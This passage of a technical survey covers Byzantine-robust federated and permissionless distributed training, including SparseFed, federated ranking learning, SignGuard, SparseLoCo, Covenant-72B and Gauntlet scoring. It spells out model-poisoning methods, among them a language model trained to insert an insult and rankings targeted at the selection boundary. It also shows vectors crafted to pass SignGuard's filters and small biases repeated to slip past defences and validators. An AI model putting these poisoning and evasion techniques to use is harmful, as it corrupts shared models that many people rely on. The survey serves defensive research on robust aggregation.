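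Panda and colleagues also tested an attacker that took part only briefly, late in the training of a language model on Reddit posts. The attacker trained the model to complete a sentence with an insult about people in Athens. The model learned this behaviour slightly faster under SparseFed than under the length limit alone, but honest training then removed it much sooner.

In an adaptive attack, the attackers knew which coordinates the server was about to apply and put their whole update into them. This gave them almost no advantage. The attack is a strong test of a single round, but it does not test the memory, which attackers could fill gradually over many rounds.

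### Voting on rankings of connections

Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) replaced gradients altogether in federated ranking learning (*FRL*), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. The method starts from a neural network with fixed random weights, and training only decides which connections to keep. This can work because a large random network contains smaller networks that perform well.

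In each round, each selected worker uses its own data to score the connections in every layer, then sends the server a ranking of them from least to most important. The server adds up each connection's positions across the rankings and keeps the half with the highest totals. This is closer to a Borda count, an election method in which voters give candidates points according to their rank, although Mozaffari and colleagues call it a majority vote.

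A valid ranking contains every connection exactly once, so an attacker can raise one connection only by lowering others. The attacker also cannot give a connection more points than the top position is worth.

Rankings take more bits than signs. In a layer with a million connections, each position takes about 20 bits. The next table shows the traffic per worker per round on CIFAR-10 and the test accuracy for different shares of attackers. There were 1,000 workers with unequal data, and the server selected 25 in each round.

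| Method | Upload (MB) | Download (MB) | No attackers | 10% attackers | 20% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.1 | 20.1 | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 20.1 | 20.1 | 85% | 56% | 21% |
| Multi-Krum | 20.1 | 20.1 | 85% | 59% | 26% |
| Sign voting | 0.6 | 20.1 | 79% | 40% | 10% |
| Rankings | 13.1 | 13.1 | 85% | 79% | 70% |
| Rankings, top half only | 6.5 | 13.1 | 78% | 42% | 40% |

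Sign voting needs a full download here because newly selected workers don't have the current model. Sending rankings cuts total traffic by 35% compared with plain averaging. Sending only the top half of each ranking cuts traffic further but loses most of the protection, and sending only the top tenth reduces accuracy to 28% even without attackers.

Mozaffari and colleagues attribute the robustness to the limited number of possible messages. That cannot explain why rankings did better than signs, because rankings allow more messages. Four connections have 24 possible rankings but only 16 combinations of signs, and the gap widens as connections are added. A more likely reason is that a false ranking matters only if it moves a connection across the boundary between the top and bottom halves, and most connections are too far from that boundary for a few attackers to do this.

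The method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its experimental results. It assumes that attackers use only their own data, and it covers a simpler vote in which workers mark the connections to keep. The guarantee need not carry over to full rankings, although Mozaffari and colleagues argue that it does. For example, three honest workers might rank a connection just inside the top half while two attackers rank it last. Three of the five workers would keep it, but its average position would be only 30% of the way up the ranking, so the server would normally drop it.

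### Attacks near the boundary

In the experiments above, the attackers against federated ranking learning reversed the ranking they expected the honest workers to produce. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* that this attack, which Mozaffari and colleagues considered the worst possible, wastes most of the attackers' influence.

Suppose four honest workers rank connections A, B, C and D, with positions worth 0 to 3 points, and the server keeps the top two. The attacker sees that the honest order is A, B, C, D.

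| Connection | Honest total | Total after a reversed ranking | Total after a targeted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Both rankings pass any format check. The reversed ranking gives three points to D, which is too far behind to benefit, so the server still keeps A and B. The targeted ranking gives three points to C and none to B, so C replaces B.

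f attackers can change a connection's total by at most f times the difference between the top and bottom positions. Gong and colleagues use this limit to identify the connections that attackers might move across the boundary. About 10% of connections are vulnerable when one of 25 workers is an attacker, and all are vulnerable when 40% of workers are attackers.

The attackers estimate the honest totals from their own data and the previous round's result, so they don't need to see the honest rankings. They then search for the rankings that change the vulnerable totals most. Across eight datasets, and with eight robust aggregation rules added to the method, attackers making up 20% of participants reduced accuracy by an average of 53% of its attack-free value, 3.7 times the effect of earlier attacks. A defence designed specifically against the new attack also failed to stop it.

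Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Denial-of-Service*, went further and made the model settle at an accuracy the attackers choose. The attackers wait until the model reaches that accuracy and save its ranking. From then on, they raise or lower the connections that honest training would move across the boundary. They also give the highest positions to the top-half connections nearest the boundary and the lowest positions to the bottom-half connections nearest it, which widens the gap that honest workers would have to close to change the model.

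The training curve looks like that of an ordinary model that has stopped improving. With 20% attackers, the final accuracy differed from the target by 0.224% on average across seven datasets and nine aggregation rules. The original claim that federated ranking learning is robust by design therefore no longer holds, although a worker still cannot ruin the model with one enormous message.

### SignGuard: comparing the proportions of signs

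SignGuard, from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, uses signs to detect attackers instead of using them as votes. Workers send full gradients, so it saves no bandwidth. The server applies two filters:

- It keeps gradients whose length is between 0.1 and 3 times the median length.
- It picks a tenth of the coordinates at random and calculates what share of each gradient's values there are positive, negative and zero. It then groups gradients with similar shares and keeps the largest group.

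The server averages the gradients that pass both filters, after shortening any that are longer than the median.

The sign filter works well against the "a little is enough" attack. Suppose the attackers subtract 0.3 standard deviations from the honest mean in every coordinate, and the mean is smaller than that everywhere. The attackers' vector is then negative in every coordinate, while an honest gradient has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative values. The filter can detect the attack from the proportion of negative values, even though each value looks normal on its own.

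Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and evenly mixed data. One version of SignGuard also compared the direction of the gradients. The best test accuracies were:

| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | A little is enough | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93% | 80% | 56% | 24% |
| Multi-Krum | 93% | 92% | 43% | 21% |
| SignGuard | 93% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
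| SignGuard, with directions | 93% | 92% | 93% | 93% |

The weaker result under sign flipping suggests that the defence can miss this attack when half of a gradient's values are positive, because reversing all the signs then leaves the proportions of positive and negative values unchanged. In this test, the basic version let through 39% of the attackers' gradients and removed 31% of the honest ones. Comparing directions reduced the share of attackers' gradients let through to 10%.

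An attacker who knows the filters can exploit the gap. If the honest gradient is (7, −5, 4, −3, 1), the attacker can send (−7, 5, −4, 3, 1). Both have length 10, three positive values and two negative ones, but they point in nearly opposite directions. Comparing directions would expose this vector, but that check is also unreliable by itself. Xu and colleagues show that a subtle malicious gradient can be closer in direction to the average than some honest gradients are.

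Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem for SignGuard assumes that the filtered result stays close to the honest mean, so it does not prove that the filter keeps it there. They leave adaptive attackers who know the defence to future work. The high accuracies they report therefore apply only to attacks that were not designed to evade SignGuard.

### Small pushes in a constant direction

Many attacks choose a new harmful direction in each round, so their effects partly cancel. Over 100 rounds, pushes of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, while pushes that keep the same sign add up to 100. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) introduces PoisonedFL, an attack that exploits this difference. The attackers pick a random sign for each coordinate and keep it throughout training. They use a statistical test to check whether the model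 is moving in the chosen direction and adjust the size of their updates accordingly.

PoisonedFL broke state-of-the-art defences in tests on five datasets. A server could look for workers whose signs never change, but the attackers could adapt and remain almost as effective.

The same strategy could exploit weaknesses in the defences described here. SparseFed's memory delays small contributions but doesn't delete them. If attackers add 0.01 to a coordinate of the average in every round, they contribute 10 over 1,000 rounds, while independent honest noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically adds up to only about 3. The attackers' contribution can then be large enough for the server to apply. Honest gradients may oppose the change once the model has moved, but the server also delays small corrections. A constant vector of ordinary length with the usual mix of signs would pass both of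 SignGuard's basic filters. In federated ranking learning, Chen and colleagues' attackers already keep the same connections on the same side of the boundary round after round.

Restricting messages or updates helps most against large distortions, which a length limit or a fixed format can stop, and against attackers who appear too rarely for their contributions to build up. It protects much less when several attackers repeat a small bias, because their messages can all be valid and still steer the model when added together.

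## Communication saved in theory and in open training runs

Compression makes uploads smaller, but total traffic also depends on what the server sends back and how many extra rounds the method needs. For methods that use full gradients, the published bounds show little or no total saving. Experiments and recent language-model training runs show much larger savings, but the defenses used in the language-model runs have no proof.

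### Bytes per round

For the 11-million-parameter ResNet-18, a full gradient takes up 44 megabytes (MB) at 32 bits per number, and its signs take up 1.4 MB. If a worker sends a tenth of the coordinates, the values take up 4.4 MB, but the server also needs their positions.

Identifying one position among 11 million takes 24 bits, so a list of positions adds 3.3 MB. A bitmap, which marks each coordinate as sent or not sent with one bit, adds 1.4 MB. It is shorter than the list whenever a worker sends more than about one coordinate in 24. With a shared mask, workers don't need to send positions because the server already has them. The table also includes the download, which comparisons of compression methods often leave out.

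| Message | Upload (MB) | Download (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 44 | 44 | 88 |
| Signs, with majority vote | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| A tenth of the coordinates, with a list of positions | 7.7 | 44 | 51.7 |
| A tenth, with a bitmap | 5.8 | 44 | 49.8 |
| A tenth, with a shared mask | 4.4 | 44 | 48.4 |
| A tenth in both directions, with bitmaps | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

Gupta and colleagues count the positions of the values sent as part of the communication for Byz-DASHA-PAGE, whose workers use separate masks. Workers could avoid sending these positions if the server sent each of them its own random seed every round and both sides computed the mask from that seed. This would also stop attackers from choosing their coordinates. Top-k workers have to send positions because the coordinates they select depend on the gradient.

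The download limits the saving much more. Most of the robust methods send every worker a full-length vector in each round, so cutting uploads by 90% cuts total traffic by only 45%. RoSDHB cannot send back only the coordinates in the mask, because its momentum changes every parameter in every round. Among the methods with a guarantee against informed attackers, Byz-EF21-BC is an exception because it compresses traffic in both directions.

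Shorter uploads can still save time on connections that upload more slowly than they download. But training time falls by a smaller proportion than traffic does. In the signSGD test, sending 32 times fewer bits cut training time by a quarter.

If Byz-VR-MARINA's workers send a full gradient in one round out of ten, their average upload rises from 5.8 to 9.6 MB. Methods that give several workers the same data multiply the computation but leave the messages unchanged.

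### Bytes multiplied by rounds

According to RoSDHB's bound, if each worker sends k values per round instead of d, reaching a given accuracy may take d/k times as many rounds, which would leave the total upload unchanged. A worker that sends a tenth of its coordinates would then upload 4.4 MB ten times instead of 44 MB once. It would also download the model ten times instead of once, so total traffic would rise from 88 to 484 MB.

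The bound for Byz-DASHA-PAGE depends on the number of workers and attackers. For full gradients and the most favourable case, Gupta and colleagues simplify it to a number of rounds proportional to

1 + 4(d/k − 1)(1/√n + √κ).

The 1/√n term shrinks as workers join, but the √κ term, which comes from the attackers, does not shrink if attackers remain the same share of workers. The table compares training at d/k = 10 with the same method without compression, using the best possible κ. It counts only the uploaded values, not their positions.

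| Workers | Attackers | Rounds | Total upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.8 times as many | 0.58 times as much |
| 1,000 | 200 | 23 times as many | 2.3 times as much |
| 100 | 1 | 8.2 times as many | 0.82 times as much |
| 100 | 5 | 13 times as many | 1.3 times as much |
| 100 | 20 | 25 times as many | 2.5 times as much |

Under this bound, compression reduces total uploads only if 1/√n + √κ is below one quarter, whatever the compression ratio. With 100 workers, that allows at most two attackers. Even with unlimited workers, fewer than 5.6% can be attackers. If the full-size download is also counted, every case in the table uses more traffic than uncompressed training.

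Rammal and colleagues proved a bound for Byz-EF21 in which the number of rounds grows as 1/ρ, so in the worst case Top-k again saves no communication. If the server and the workers each send a tenth of the coordinates, training could take 100 times as many rounds and ten times the traffic. Real gradients may be much easier to compress. If a tenth of the coordinates always contains 90% of the squared length of the vector a worker compresses, ρ is 0.9 and the factor 1/ρ is only 1.1.

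These figures are all upper bounds, so compression may still save communication even though the theory doesn't guarantee it. In the MNIST test with one attacker, sending a tenth of the coordinates raised RoSDHB's rounds from 11 to 21, well below the 110 at which the upload saving would disappear. Uploads fell about fivefold, but total traffic, including model downloads, was about 5% higher than without compression.

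The theory is more favourable when workers use minibatches. In long, high-accuracy runs of Byz-EF21-SGDM, the bound on the number of rounds hardly depends on the compressor, so nearly all of the saving on each upload carries over to the whole run.

### Fewer and smaller messages for language models

Since 2025, several language-model projects have let anyone on the internet contribute computing power. Their workers cut most of their traffic by communicating rarely and compressing what they send.

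SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced, combines the two. Each worker starts from the shared model and trains alone for a number of steps with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. It then computes the difference between the old and new parameters, called a pseudo-gradient, and prepares its message as follows:

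1. It adds the remainder left over from earlier rounds, multiplied by 0.95.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 coordinates and keeps the largest few in each block.
3. It rounds the kept values to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits per value.
4. It stores whatever the message leaves out as the new remainder.

The workers average these messages and apply the result to the model. Sarfi and colleagues compared SparseLoCo with other methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) with eight workers, all honest. Like SparseLoCo, DiLoCo communicates only once every 15 steps, but it sends every coordinate. DeMo compresses its messages but communicates at every step. Total communication is the message size multiplied by the number of messages, and a lower loss is better.

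| Method | Coordinates sent | One message | Messages | Total per worker | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW at every step | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

At 3.12% density, SparseLoCo sent almost 900 times less data than AdamW, with nearly the same loss. Communicating less often accounted for a factor of 15, and shorter messages for a factor of 59. All methods processed the same number of tokens, so extra rounds did not offset the saving. However, the gap in loss grew with the number of workers. With 32 workers, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.77, while AdamW's stayed at 2.69.

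Two further tests matter for robust methods. Sending one bit per value instead of two raised the loss to 4.79, so this design cannot simply switch to signs. Choosing coordinates at random also did much worse than choosing the largest:

| Coordinates sent | Loss, random coordinates | Loss, largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56% | 3.05 | 2.74 |
| 3.12% | 2.98 | 2.70 |
| 6.25% | 2.93 | 2.71 |

RoSDHB depends on a random mask, so a language-model run that used it might lose much of this quality. The test does not settle the question, because SparseLoCo uses error feedback on the workers, while RoSDHB uses momentum on the server.

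### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published use of SparseLoCo, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. As of March 2026, the run was the largest of its kind. Each worker needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors and trained for 30 steps, or 20 minutes, between messages. At most 20 workers contributed to each update.

Workers sent 64 of the 4,096 coordinates in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Positions made up 86% of the message. In theory 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that coding close to this limit added too much overhead. The July 2026 version of the SparseLoCo paper describes a code that comes within 0.6 bits of the limit for similar settings, with negligible overhead.

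At this rate, a message for the whole model takes up about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. But no central server combines the messages, so every worker uploads its own to cloud storage and downloads everyone else's. With 20 workers, each uploads 2 gigabytes and downloads 37. Messages from 73 workers would together be as large as the model itself at 16 bits per parameter.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds per round, so the processors were computing 94.5% of the time. They also state that no worker exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent, because at those speeds the downloads would take about ten minutes and the upload more than two. If one followed the other, the processors would be computing only about 62% of the time. The download time would be close to the reported 70 seconds if the limits were in megabytes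 per second instead of megabits.

The finished model was about as good as older models trained in conventional data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) compares it to a standard model from 2023 or 2024. Different training data may explain part of the gaps in scores, so the effect of compression cannot be isolated from these results.

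### How Gauntlet scores untrusted workers

Covenant-72B selects its workers with Gauntlet, a scoring system that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. A machine called a validator keeps its own copy of the model and judges the updates:

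1. Each worker receives its own share of the data, trains on it and publishes a compressed update before a deadline.
2. The validator checks that updates are on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of each worker's parameters with its own, which exposes workers whose models have fallen behind.
3. It picks a few workers at random, applies each one's update to its own copy of the model, and measures how much the loss falls on random data. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so it turns the rankings into a long-term rating, much as in chess.
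4. It repeats the measurement on the data assigned to that worker. An update from a worker that really trained on this data should help more there than on random data, while a copied update should not.
5. It combines the results into a score. Only the workers with the highest scores contribute to the average, and they also earn the most.

In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator tested five workers per round and the top 15 contributed. The workers scaled every update to the same length before averaging. They then took the sign of each coordinate of the average, so every parameter moved by a fixed amount. Covenant-72B also scales the updates, but relative to their median length, and it doesn't take the signs of the average.

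An advantage of the loss test over robust aggregation rules is that it does not need an honest majority among the workers, but it does need an honest validator. In the first run, the validator with the largest stake (money deposited as security) chose the contributing workers. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) reports that across the network, stake strongly predicted earnings while good performance brought only a weak reward, which is a reason not to rely on payments alone to keep participants honest.

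The project also depended on one company's support. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant AI, which developed the system, left Bittensor in April 2026, and a trillion-parameter successor was planned without it.

### Attacks on the live runs

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the project, reports that on one Christmas Day someone disrupted the whole training run by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values, and that the developers worked for 48 hours to fix it. Sending very large values is the simplest attack on an average, and scaling all updates to the same length stops it.

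Other participants copied updates or did good work until they had a high score and then switched off their machines. Learn Bittensor also puts the tolerance of such training at only 5 to 7.5% but gives no derivation.

An attacker could use the same delay to do damage. The first run had about 200 processors and a round every 84 seconds. If each processor belonged to a separate worker, the validator would have tested a given worker's effect on the loss once every 40 rounds on average, or about once an hour. A worker already among the top 15 could have sent harmful updates until its next test. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour may escape the scoring and that one bad update can get through before the score falls.

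Attacks are also possible when all updates have equal length. Minibatch noise makes honest updates point in different directions. Suppose each honest update has length 1, but its component in the useful direction is only 0.2 and the rest cancels in the average. With 16 honest workers, the useful components add up to 3.2. Four attackers that send vectors of length 1 in the opposite direction add −4 and reverse the step. An attacker can also concentrate its update in a hundredth of the usual number of coordinates, which makes each value ten times larger for the same length.

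The loss test should catch updates that clearly make the model worse. It is less suited to catching targeted attacks, because an update can lower the average loss while adding a small hidden behaviour.

There is little evidence of how well these defences work. In simulations, the rating distinguished an ordinary worker from one that processed twice the data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither of those two was malicious. Lidin and colleagues write that equal lengths greatly reduced the influence of Byzantine workers, but they give no measurements.

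In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 workers submitted updates each round, and updates from 16.9 were used. Part of the gap comes from a limit of 20 contributors per round, and Lidin and colleagues do not break down the rest into attacks, copying and poor work. The runs withstood participants who wanted to be paid for less work, a weaker test than withstanding saboteurs who know the defence.

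### Why the runs have no proven defence

Neither run uses an aggregation rule with a robustness proof. Filtering messages by length and averaging vectors of equal length both lack a finite κ, because one attacker can shift the result even when all the honest workers agree. Lidin and colleagues (2025) considered the more sophisticated methods but rejected them because many add substantial overhead or slow convergence.

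Replacing the average with the coordinate-wise median would probably fail too, as it does on other sparse messages. When 20 workers each send one coordinate in 64, each coordinate receives 0.3 values on average. Error feedback would not recover the values that the median ignores, because a worker deletes a value from its remainder after sending it.

Methods that store a vector for each worker avoid this problem but need a lot of memory. Gupta and colleagues count 2(n+1) full-length vectors on the server for both RoSDHB and Byz-DASHA-PAGE. For 20 workers and 72 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 6 terabytes, and without a central server every worker would have to store that much. The proofs also assume that workers send gradients or momentum, not the result of 30 steps with AdamW. Gupta and colleagues list several local steps per round as future work.

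*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) presents a protocol for training among untrusted workers, with convergence guarantees for convex and non-convex losses. The protocol limits the effect of outliers and recomputes the gradients of randomly chosen workers, and the extra communication it needs does not grow with the number of parameters. Gauntlet deliberately lets workers change their training method or use more data, so a validator that recomputed their updates could not expect an exact match.

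Robust aggregation also requires every worker to have the whole model. When smaller machines each hold only some of the layers, they pass intermediate results to one another instead of sending gradients to a server to combine. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, note that robust aggregation does not apply to such training and propose checking the intermediate results.
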